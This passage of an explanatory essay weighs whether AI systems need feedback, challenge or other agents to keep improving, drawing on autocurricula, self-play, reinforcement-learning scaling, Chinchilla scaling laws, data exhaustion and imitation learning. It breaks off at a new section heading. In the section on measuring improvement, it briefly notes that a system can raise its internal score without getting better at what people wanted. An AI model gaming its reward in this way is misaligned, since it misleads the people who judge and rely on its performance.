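# Do AI systems need feedback and challenge from other agents to keep improving?

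## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

In machine learning, a program acquires an ability from data or experience, without a programmer writing out the rules. Nearly all current AI systems are made this way, including the large language models behind chatbots. They get better with more training, but the gains tend to shrink and sometimes stop, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame isolation, arguing that intelligence grows only when a learner acts, gets a response and has to adapt, so a system cut off from other minds must stagnate.

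The thesis has several versions, which make different claims. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, argued that a solitary learner can become only as clever as its surroundings require (their example is a person playing Go with no opponent), whereas learners that interact keep creating new problems for one another. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) holds that capability is "earned, again and again, through interaction", but that any environment that responds will do, so other agents have no special role. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, argued by contrast that a system sealed off from the world can master any skill if it has good enough feedback, broad enough experience and enough capacity. One can accept Schaul's position and reject that of Leibo and colleagues, because feedback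 need not come from another agent.

### How a program learns

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train a language model on text, a computer hides the next word of a passage, has the model assign a probability to every candidate, and measures the prediction error, which is large when the model gave the real word a low probability. The computer then uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. This update is called a gradient step and is written w := w − α∇E(w), where w stands for the parameters, E for the error and α for the size of the step. Training on data repeats this step a great many times.

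The word "feedback" is more useful if kept for signals that depend on what a system did and show how well it did. Prediction error could be called feedback in a looser sense, since it depends on the model's guess. But the passage being predicted stays the same whatever the model guesses, and it doesn't show what the model's own sentences would have led to.

Reinforcement learning supplies that signal through a cycle of trying, scoring and adjusting. In the experiments reported in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem and received a score, called the reward, for each one. The training program then subtracted the average reward of the 16. If four answers are right and a right answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25,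 and the gradient step makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This matters to the dispute because an improving model gets all 16 answers right on more and more problems, and something has to supply new ones it can learn from.

Training on data can also mean imitating worked solutions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation with reward in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, reward strengthened every approach that led to a right answer, while imitation strengthened only the approaches the teacher demonstrated.

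### Five claims, and a program learning chess

The thesis about isolation combines five claims about what an AI system needs to keep improving. From weakest to strongest, they are that it needs new data, feedback on its own actions, feedback from another agent (a separate decision-maker, human or machine), an adversarial agent, and an agent unlike itself.

Suppose a chess program trains on ten thousand master games by predicting the master's next move, and eventually learns all it can from them. New data would mean more games from outside. Feedback would mean that the program chooses moves itself and receives a result. This does not require an opponent, since the program could solve checkmate puzzles marked by a checker, a separate program that applies the rules and learns nothing. Another agent could be a coach who grades its moves. An adversary adds something that a coach may not, because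 an opponent trying to win steers the game towards positions that the program handles badly. An opponent unlike the program adds something more, because a copy may share the program's blind spots and so never exploit them.

The claims do not quite form a strict ladder, because the order fails at both ends. An adversary is an agent, and feedback from an agent is feedback, so a system that kept improving with no feedback at all would refute the feedback claim and every claim above it. It would not refute the separate claim about new data. Games that the program generates itself do not count as new data here, because otherwise that claim would be trivially true of anything that acts. At the top, a coach from a different school of chess is unlike the learner but is not its adversary, so the highest claim does not strictly imply the one below it.

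### Three ways to measure improvement

Improvement is relative to some measure. Schaul places the judge of performance outside the learning system, so that its judgments cannot influence training. That separation is worth keeping because a system can raise its internal score without getting better at what people wanted.

Performance in games is usually measured by Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points predicts 64 percent, and a lead of 400 predicts 91. *KnightCap*, by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, described a chess program that learned in the late 1990s by playing people and other programs on an internet server. After each game it adjusted its evaluation of positions towards its own later evaluations and the final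 result. Its rating rose from about 1650 to 2150 in 308 games, roughly from competent amateur to master. By the Elo formula, the later version should score about 95 percent against the earlier one. But ratings are relative to the pool of players, and Baxter and colleagues found that ratings on a second server ran 200 to 250 points higher than on the first. A single number also can't represent the relative strength of three players if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

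The solve rate is the share of a fixed set of problems that the system gets right, so it does not depend on rivals. Khatri and colleagues measured it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, averaging over 16 answers to each.

A third measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers have to estimate p, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that using the observed success rate in this formula underestimates pass@k on average. To correct this, researchers can draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 answers are correct, which gives a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10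 of about 0.94.

Pass@1 and pass@1024 can move in opposite directions. A model might solve one of a test's two problems half the time and the other once in a hundred attempts. If training raises the first rate to 100 percent and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 roughly doubles, from 25.5 to 50 percent, while pass@1024 falls from nearly 100 percent to 50. Cheng and colleagues most often found that pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell after reinforcement learning, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, both rose in one of their models, pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. A system that improves may therefore have learned to do something new, or it may only do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Even a rise in pass@1024 doesn't settle which, because the original model may already have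 been able to find the solution once in a million attempts.

### Necessary, sufficient, or just faster

An ingredient is necessary if nothing improves without it and sufficient if its presence guarantees improvement. It may be neither and still make improvement faster. KnightCap shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. Baxter and colleagues trained a second version for 600 games against itself, twice as many as in the original run, and it scored 11 percent against the version trained on the server.

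That is weaker evidence for a need for unlike opponents than it looks, because the program was deterministic and tended to play nearly the same game each time it played itself. The human opponents were unlike the program, but they also brought variety.

Players on the server also preferred opponents of about their own strength, so KnightCap faced stronger opponents as it improved. In the experiment, KnightCap improved much more slowly with one form of self-play than with one form of play against strangers. This does not show that self-play must fail, and self-play later produced some of the strongest board-game programs.

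Feedback may be necessary but not sufficient. Schaul points out that even a perfectly reliable score doesn't help with a good move that the learner never tries. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that language models learning chess by reinforcement learning levelled off in puzzle accuracy, even though an expert critic scored their moves. Training them first on 1,000 worked examples of chess reasoning from a stronger model did not raise the plateau. The researchers suspected that the models lacked chess knowledge, in which case they needed data rather than an opponent.

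A slower climb also differs from a lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues fitted their training runs with the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R(C) is the solve rate after an amount of computation C, R₀ the starting rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. At three times C_mid, a run with B = 1 has made 75 percent of its eventual gain and a run with B = 2 has made 90 percent, yet both end at the same A. Early results can mislead about which method is better. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write longer answers, progress was slower at first and the fitted ceiling was higher.

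A ceiling in this sense is specific to a training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, with no new data and no new agent. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a small language model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. With the original 16 attempts per problem, its mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.02 in 134 hours. With 512 attempts, it reached 62.62 in 98 hours and 63.03 in 174. The gains are small, and on some tests neither method helped. Still, because more attempts per problem raised the score, the plateau was not a limit on learning without other agents.

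A model can also plateau on one measure while improving on others. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model whose move accuracy levelled off in the same way, while reinforcement learning reduced its illegal moves and ended its false claims of checkmate.

### Taking one thing away

The natural way to test whether a method needs something is an ablation, an experiment that removes that part, trains again and measures how much performance drops. The result depends on which other parts remain. For example, the arithmetic fix that greatly raised the ceiling in the basic recipe made little difference to a model of the same size once Khatri and colleagues had added their other improvements. Likewise, removing an opponent from a system that still has a reliable checker is a different test from removing an opponent that was the only source of feedback.

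"Isolated" can therefore mean at least four things: no new data, no checker, no other learner, or no people. These conditions can vary independently. Schaul's example of a closed system contains a program that writes proofs, a proof checker and a stock of conjectures, so it has plenty of feedback even though nothing enters from outside. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as improving itself when no person annotates or corrects its work along the way, even if other models teach or grade it.

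What a system starts with also matters. KnightCap began its successful run with sensible values for the chess pieces. When Baxter and colleagues instead started every piece at the value of a pawn, it gained only 300 rating points in more than 1,000 games. A language model starts with far more, because it has already learned from a large body of human writing. Removing people from its later training does not remove that contribution.

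People also intervene between runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that in nearly all of them the training signal was automatic, but people audited the results and decided what to deploy. It also cites Anthropic's account that its model Claude wrote over 80 percent of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing research directions remained a bottleneck. A single run may proceed for weeks without human judgement, but between models, developers study each failure and choose the next experiment. Because of this human work, steady progress from one model to the next is poor evidence that a system can improve alone. A stalled run also gives little reason to expect later models to stop improving.

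With those distinctions in place, each claim has an observation that would count against it:

| Improvement needs | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| New data | A system trained only on its starting material and its own output keeps pace with one that receives fresh outside data |
| Feedback on its own actions | A system with no signal of how well it did keeps pace with one that receives scores |
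| Feedback from another agent | A system alone with a checker keeps pace with one that also has partners or opponents |
| An adversary | A system with only cooperative or neutral agents keeps pace with one that faces opponents |
| An agent unlike the learner | A system that meets only copies of itself keeps pace with one that meets varied agents |

"Keeps pace" has to mean that one system scores as high as the other on an outside test once both have had enough computation for their performance to level off. A weaker reading is that AI systems need feedback and challenge from other agents to improve at all, which a single system that improves somewhat without them would disprove. The stronger reading is about endless improvement, which no finite experiment can observe. A result in chess, where the rules determine who won, may not carry over to essay writing, where no such check exists.

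## Why think that a mind without others stops improving?

The best-known argument that a lone learner must stagnate uses the board game Go. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to enclose more territory than the other. Leibo and colleagues consider the game without White. Black then tries to surround as much of the board as possible, and they take the best solution to be a ring of 72 stones around the edge, which encloses the other 289 points. (Under the scoring rules of real Go, the puzzle is even easier, because one black stone on an empty board already claims the other 360 points.) Either way, someone learning by trial and error soon finds the best play and cannot improve with further practice.

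With White back on the board, every white stone blocks Black's expansion, and the value of a black move depends on how White replies. If White changes style, a plan that used to win may start to lose, and Black has to learn again. People have played two-player Go for thousands of years without exhausting it.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. A learner becomes only as capable as its tasks require.
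2. Once it has mastered a fixed set of tasks, it has nothing left to learn from them.
3. So a learner that keeps improving needs a continuing supply of new tasks.
4. People cannot design new tasks by hand fast enough.
5. When learners interact, a change in one learner's behaviour changes the tasks that the others face.
6. So interacting learners can keep supplying one another with new tasks.

Leibo and colleagues call the shortage of hand-made tasks "the problem problem". Researchers at the time were training programs in simulated 3D worlds to run mazes, forage and take tests borrowed from psychology. Building each world took about as much work as designing a video game.

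The opening premise is a little too strong, because learners can sometimes do harder tasks than the ones they trained on. A child who practises addition on three-digit numbers, for example, can often add ten-digit ones. The larger problem is that the conclusion is only that interacting learners *can* keep improving. Showing that a mind without others *must* stop requires a further premise, that nothing except other learners can supply new tasks indefinitely. Leibo and colleagues do not argue for that premise. They hold only that interaction "sometimes" generates new challenges, and they list as an open question whether the challenges would be diverse enough.

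The Go example can't supply the missing premise either, because bringing White back both adds another agent and turns a trivial puzzle into a very hard one. Some solitary puzzles are very hard too. And if White followed the same fixed strategy in every game, Black would eventually learn to beat it and stop improving, despite having an opponent.

### Challenges from rivals and challenges from within

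Leibo and colleagues use the term "autocurriculum" for the sequence of challenges that interacting learners create for one another. They define a challenge as any change in how well one way of behaving works compared with the alternatives. A reinforcement learner ordinarily has to divide its effort between exploiting what already works and exploring what might work better. In an autocurriculum it can keep doing what seems best, because the other learners' changes in behavior carry it into unfamiliar situations anyway.

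An exogenous challenge comes from a competitor. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, one player's new strategy changes the opponent's best reply. Once the opponent has learned that reply, the first player has a reason to change again, which can lead to a long arms race.

An endogenous challenge comes from conflict among the members of a group. Suppose herders share a pasture. Each gains by grazing one more animal, while everyone shares the loss of grass, so the pasture deteriorates, and no herder can save it by holding back alone. The group can agree to punish overgrazing, but punishing people takes effort and each herder would rather leave it to the others, so the solution creates a second problem of the same kind. The group might hire watchmen, but then someone has to make sure the watchmen do their job. Leibo and colleagues suggest that such problems can grow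 steadily in scope. None of this requires anyone to try to make the others lose, so even if autocurricula were indispensable, a learner would not necessarily need an adversary.

Leibo and colleagues also concede that an autocurriculum can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who meets a lot of rock learns to play paper, the opponent moves to scissors, and the player goes back to rock. Each shift is a real challenge, but the players keep returning to the same three moves. Other animals also compete and cooperate, yet they have not built up technology as people have. Leibo and colleagues think the difference is an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets a human group keep old solutions while it finds new ones. That seems plausible, but it means that improvement depends on memory as well as on other agents, and a solitary computer program could have plenty of memory.

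### Other agents as a source of data

The argument applies to data as well as tasks. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that the bottleneck in AI is moving from absorbing data to producing new data. Their example is the double-slit experiment, in which light passing through two slits produced a pattern that helped prompt quantum physics. They say a program trained on everything people knew beforehand could not have predicted the result.

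Reinforcement learning escapes this limit in principle, since the learner generates its own data by acting, but in practice it tends to get stuck. In a small world that never changes, the learner settles into a routine and sees nothing new. In a large world, the behaviour that would earn a reward may be so complex that the learner almost never finds it by chance. Designers can add a bonus for novelty, but they then have to decide which kinds are worth pursuing.

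Other agents help with both problems. They keep changing the world, and they can provide challenges of about the right difficulty. A beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would lose every game and never receive a reward, whereas two beginners can each win some games and improve together. This advantage comes from the matched difficulty, which a well-graded book of puzzles also provides.

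Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that programs with many interacting agents still fail at compounding innovation, in which each invention opens the way to the next. Arms races alone seem to stop producing new strategies eventually. In two-player zero-sum games, the useful strategies shrink as skill rises to a small set that beat one another in a cycle. Copying can also displace inventing because it takes less effort.

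Some of the biological evidence that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues present counts against the idea that a mind needs others to improve. In the most tightly integrated insect societies, specialised castes evolved smaller brains, and in social mammals brain size declines as group members become more closely related. In such cases the group may gain abilities without its members gaining any. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect that combining several social mechanisms will succeed where each has had only partial success, but no existing system has confirmed this.

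### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, broadened the argument in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion would begin with an AI slightly better than people at designing AI. It would build a better AI, which would build a better one still, and so on. Chollet objected that intelligence does not reside in a brain alone. Children who grew up without human company did not develop language or ordinary human abilities, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have met few intellectual challenges. In his view, the environment is now the bottleneck, and it is civilisation as a whole that improves itself.

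Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" for the program that would start the process, answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He compared the isolated children to the visual part of the brain, which develops badly without light. Light was always present while the brain evolved, so genes could come to rely on it. Human children likewise always grew up among people. Their dependence on company shows what human development came to rely on, which may not be what every possible intelligence needs. The cases are also hard to interpret because these children lost language, teaching and ordinary care at once.

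Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games and reached a vastly superhuman level of Go in three days by playing itself. No person could rediscover the art of Go alone and then defeat the masters. He asked why, if a program could do that in Go, one could not do the same in general reasoning or science. He added that human civilisation also taught itself, since it had no aliens to learn from.

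But civilisation is hardly a lone mind. It received no outside help, but billions of people within it argued, competed and copied one another, so it was isolated only as a whole. AlphaGo Zero is ambiguous in a similar but milder way, because it always had an opponent, even though that opponent was itself. It showed that a program can master Go without human teachers, but not whether it can do so without an opponent. Yudkowsky also cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were coordinating their moves online. The game shows that one mind can outperform many, but Kasparov had become strong by playing other people.

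The most useful point in MIRI's reply is that an intelligence could require some experience of its surroundings without requiring so much, or experience of such a kind, that progress would be slow. Chollet's argument depends on the stronger claim. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's own extrapolation from Go to scientific research, where experiments take time and there is no score.

### Primates, Tasmania and bacteria

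Much of the appeal of the social view comes from biology and anthropology. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976) that primates evolved intelligence largely to deal with one another. Leibo and colleagues treat his theory as an example of an autocurriculum, since clever companions make it worthwhile to be cleverer still, until anatomy prevents the brain from growing further. More recently, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* that intelligence is "fundamentally social", and point out that primate species living in larger troops tend to have larger brains.

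DeCasien, Williams and Higham reached a different conclusion in *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (2017). They compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains for their bodies than leaf-eaters. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so finding it may favor memory and planning. It also contains more accessible energy than leaves, so it may help supply the energy a large brain needs. Group size is a crude measure of how demanding social life is, and the study doesn't rule out that companions mattered. But it does weaken the inference from big brains to social pressure, because finding food could also have driven some of the growth in brain size.

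The Tasmanian case concerns culture. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants lacked bone tools, fitted winter clothing and much of the fishing equipment found on the mainland. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, argued in 2004 that a small, isolated population had lost skills it once had. In his model, each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread β, and occasionally a learner surpasses the model. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

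Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group has more chances of a lucky improvement. If α is eight times β, for example, skill rises in groups of more than about 1,700 people and declines in smaller ones.

Henrich's critics doubt that this happened. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' technology was adequate for the way they lived, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the risks of their environment than on the size of their population. Vaesen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. If they are right, the Tasmanians may have given up some tools because the tools were no longer worth making.

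Even if Henrich is right, his model gives limited support to the thesis about AI. Other people matter in it only as sources to copy from, since it includes no competition or criticism. A computer program can also copy its parameters exactly, so the copying loss α would be zero.

The third case is the Red Queen hypothesis, which the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 and named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place. According to the hypothesis, a species has to keep evolving to hold its position because its competitors, predators and parasites are evolving too. This suggests, but does not establish, that a species in an unchanging environment would soon stop adapting.

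Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* tests that inference fairly directly. Since 1988 his laboratory has kept twelve populations in flasks, moving a sample of each to fresh broth every day, with the same small supply of sugar. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations. Fitness here means how fast the bacteria grow in direct competition with their ancestor. They compared two curves for fitness w after t generations:

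w = 1 + at / (b + t)  and  w = (1 + bt)^a

with a and b fitted separately for each. The curve on the left approaches a ceiling of 1 + a. The curve on the right slows down but has no ceiling, and it fitted better. When the researchers fitted it only to the first 20,000 generations, it also predicted the later ones well. A ceiling may still lie further off, but the bacteria had certainly not stagnated.

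Good and colleagues sequenced DNA from the populations through 60,000 generations and reported in 2017 that in at least nine of the twelve, separate lineages had coexisted for long periods. Bacteria change the broth that other bacteria live in, so their environment changed even though the experimenters held conditions constant. Defenders of the social view can fairly call this an autocurriculum that arose on its own. But populations outside the nine also gained fitness, which suggests that the gains didn't require coexisting lineages. The experiment shows that adaptation can continue for a very long time without a changing predator or climate. It doesn't show whether a lone organism would keep improving, because bacteria in every flask competed for the same sugar from the first day.

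### Experience, whoever supplies it

On a rival view, improvement depends on the quality of a learner's experience, and other agents are only one source of that experience. None of Schaul's three conditions for improvement in a closed system requires another agent. The conditions are good feedback, broad experience (which he calls "coverage") and enough capacity. He adds that the feedback has to stay in line with what whoever judges the system from outside cares about.

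Feedback is the harder condition for a language model to meet. Reinforcement learning can correct bad behaviour when the score is right, but it can't correct a bad score. Schaul thinks no current way of training language models provides feedback good enough for a closed system to improve in language generally. Next-word prediction is tied to real text, but it is a poor measure of usefulness and offers no guidance beyond that text. Human preferences measure the right thing, but collecting them means taking input from outside, so the system is no longer closed. A model trained to imitate those preferences keeps the system closed, but its scores become unreliable as the learner moves away from the examples the preference model was trained on.

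Schaul discusses other agents as part of coverage. He proposes that language models play many different "language games", each with written rules and a score, and he expects games with several players to provide some of the variety that learning needs. He imagines a circle of philosophers deliberating undisturbed for thousands of years, and thinks they would have an advantage over one person talking to himself for as long. So a closed system can contain several agents. But Schaul offers this advantage as an intuition, and even if he is right, it wouldn't show that other agents are necessary.

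Leibo and colleagues can accept all three of Schaul's conditions and argue that a lone learner will fail the one on coverage, because it runs out of new situations. Schaul's claim would still hold, because it is conditional on broad coverage. They would then disagree about whether anything besides other learners can keep coverage broad, and neither argument settles that.

*Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports that David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, see learning from experience as the next phase of AI and a path to superhuman intelligence. They argue that human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science. Their agents would act over long periods and receive rewards based on what happened in the environment, whereas current systems often depend on a person's advance judgement.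 For example, an engineer might score a bridge design from a drawing, whereas a sensor on the finished bridge would measure the consequences of that design. The sensor's readings may reveal something that no engineer knew, even though the sensor is not an agent.

Silver and Sutton's proposal allows for other agents, since a person or another program can be part of the environment. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes systems that learn autonomously through "their own interactions and observations", a phrase that leaves open what they interact with. Chollet's emphasis on surroundings fits Silver and Sutton's view better than the social one, because a laboratory or a body is also part of an intelligence's surroundings.

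### A rich world with no other learner in it

The argument from Go shows that a poor environment limits a learner. To show that solitude limits it, we would have to compare learners in equally rich environments, some with other agents and some without. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) comes close to providing the second case, a learner alone in a rich environment. Jiang shares Leibo and colleagues' worry that a learner stops improving once it has mastered its set of simulated worlds, so he has a computer generate new ones.

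In one of his methods, the computer creates simple levels at random, such as small mazes, and estimates the learner's regret on each, which is how far its score falls short of the best possible. It keeps the levels with high regret, trains the learner on them, edits them slightly and tests the edited versions. As the learner improves, easy levels drop out because its regret on them is low. Levels that began almost empty became intricate, both in mazes and in rough terrain for a simulated two-legged walker. The growing difficulty resembles an arms race, but the learner has no opponent that is also learning.

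On a set of 16 video games, Jiang found that a learner generalised better when levels were chosen by how much it could still gain from them, instead of being drawn evenly. In seven of the games, this significantly narrowed the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar levels. In a car-racing simulator, he also tried a generator that was itself a learner, rewarded for designing tracks on which one driver did much better than another. It often found simple tracks that happened to suit the favoured driver. Picking the hardest of many random tracks produced courses more like those people design for real racing. So a second learner is not always a better source of challenges than a fixed rule.

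A defender of the social view could answer that the level-picking program is an agent too, and Jiang does call such programs "teachers". But if any procedure that selects tasks counts as an agent, the claim that learners need other agents becomes true by definition. A better objection is that people wrote the simulators and fixed what a level could contain, so the supply of new challenges is vast but not open-ended, and all of these experiments ended after a limited amount of training. They show that difficulty can rise with ability without a rival, as long as the environment contains harder tasks. Mathematics may be such an environment, since its unsolved problems will not run out and a program can check a proof without an opponent.

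## What can a system learn with no feedback on its own actions?

Jiang's learners had no rival, but they received a score on every level they attempted. A language model gets no such score during pretraining, the long first stage in which it predicts the next word of text that people wrote. The model still improves, so not all improvement requires feedback on one's own actions.

### Scaling on a fixed stock of text

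In practice pretraining works, and its progress is regular enough to fit with a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) They described the final prediction error, or loss, by

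L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because people's next words are never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to the runs.

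Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, repeated the fit on data that they read off a published chart. The original fitting program, it turned out, had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With these constants, doubling the text shrinks the data term by 22 percent, and doubling the parameters shrinks the size term by 21 percent. The loss keeps falling towards 1.82 as long as both the text and the model grow, but never reaches it. Each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before, and halving the data term takes nearly seven times as much text. If the text stops growing, the data term stays the same, however large the model becomes.

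DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. The corrected formula gives them losses of about 2.00 and 1.97. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0. The gain came from using the same computation to train a smaller model on more text, and nobody marked either model's answers during pretraining.

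So a system can improve a great deal without feedback on its own actions. It is harder to tell from the formula how far the improvement goes. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, about as large as the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so the floor is uncertain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula predicts poorly for training runs much larger than the ones used to fit it. The formula covers only fresh text, because in all of the original runs the model saw less than one full pass through its data. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes through the same text worked almost as well as new text, and that the benefit faded after that.

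### How much text is left

This kind of progress depends on D continuing to grow. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text more than once. If trends at the time continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, the same group had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) reports that much had changed between the two estimates, including better ways of training on the same text several times.

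The date could also come sooner, because developers often train small models on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' work would suggest. That work implies that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers exceed that because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model with extra training is cheap to run afterwards.

Elon Musk has claimed that AI training had already "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. If he meant public text, the claim looks too strong. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, some of which other models had written. That total is about an eighth of the estimated stock of public text. Access to text is a separate problem. Exame's *Quanto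 custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79 percent of large news sites now block AI companies' crawlers, though it doesn't name the survey. It also reports that Reddit earns about $60 million a year from licensing its discussions.

A system can learn more from a limited supply of data if the data is selected well. Yang and colleagues describe a crawler that predicts, before downloading a web page, how useful the page will be for training. It visited 21 percent of the pages and achieved more than 95 percent of the performance that ideal selection would have given.

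Running out of text may matter less for prediction than it seems. At 300 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a data term of about 0.01, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. That is far outside the range where anyone has checked the formula. But if it is even roughly right, a model that had read everything would already predict people's writing nearly as well as anything could. More text of the same kind would help little, because the remaining limit would come from the writers rather than the amount of text.

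### Can an imitator beat its teachers?

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them in chess, even though a perfect predictor of human behavior would reproduce human mistakes as often as people make them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained language models on the moves of online chess games, keeping only games by players rated below a chosen cap. A model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500. By the Elo formula, it should score about 95 percent against the best players in its training data.

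This happened because the model averaged out the errors of the players it learned from. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the good move, and the rest split evenly among six bad ones, 10 percent each. A model that learns these proportions and draws its moves from them will find the good move 40 percent of the time, like a typical player. If it always plays the most probable move instead, it will find the good move every time. This is like taking a vote among the players, and their mistakes cancel because they make different ones. But if half of them make the same mistake, the model will make it whenever that position comes up.

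The improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiment depended on choosing the most probable moves and on variety among the teachers. A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also exceeded that rating, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed theirs. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the stronger players' games. Averaging also works only once, because a model that already plays the majority's choice everywhere gains nothing more from it. It also discards good ideas that almost nobody has.

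A model pretrained on human text receives no feedback of its own, but it learns from the results of feedback that other people received. The chess players in the data had learned by playing and losing, and human text in general records what people found out by running experiments, being contradicted and trying again. Pretraining therefore doesn't prove that feedback is dispensable. It may be more accurate to say that a learner doesn't need its own feedback, provided that someone else had it.

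### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Predicting a move in someone else's game is easier than playing a whole game, because the teacher reached every position in the record. A learner that acts for itself will make mistakes and reach positions the teacher never faced. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2011. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in situations that the expert visits, its total loss over a task of T steps can exceed the expert's by up to about T²ε.

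The square arises because an early mistake can make every later step go wrong. A car that drifts off the road with probability 0.001 in each second, and can never get back, will on average spend about 5 seconds of a 100-second drive off the road, and about 19 seconds of a 200-second drive. Doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the time off the road. If the car could return to the road within a second, doubling the drive would only double that time.

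Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the learner drive, ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, add those answers to the training data, and train again. The total error then grows in proportion to T, as long as the expert could recover from any single mistake with a bounded amount of further error. In a kart-racing video game, more laps of expert driving did not help a plain imitator, because the laps were all alike and seldom showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of corrections, the learner no longer fell off the track.

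Those corrections are feedback on the learner's own actions, so in this experiment feedback achieved what more data of the same kind did not. The expert coached the learner, but a program that knew the right steering angle could have done this equally well.

Later theory weakened the case somewhat. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that, for a broad class of problems, imitation alone can also keep total error proportional to T if training minimises the same kind of loss that language models use. The assumption that errors are permanent is also doubtful for language models, because human writing contains many passages in which someone notices and corrects a mistake, and a model can imitate those too.

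### Training on one's own output

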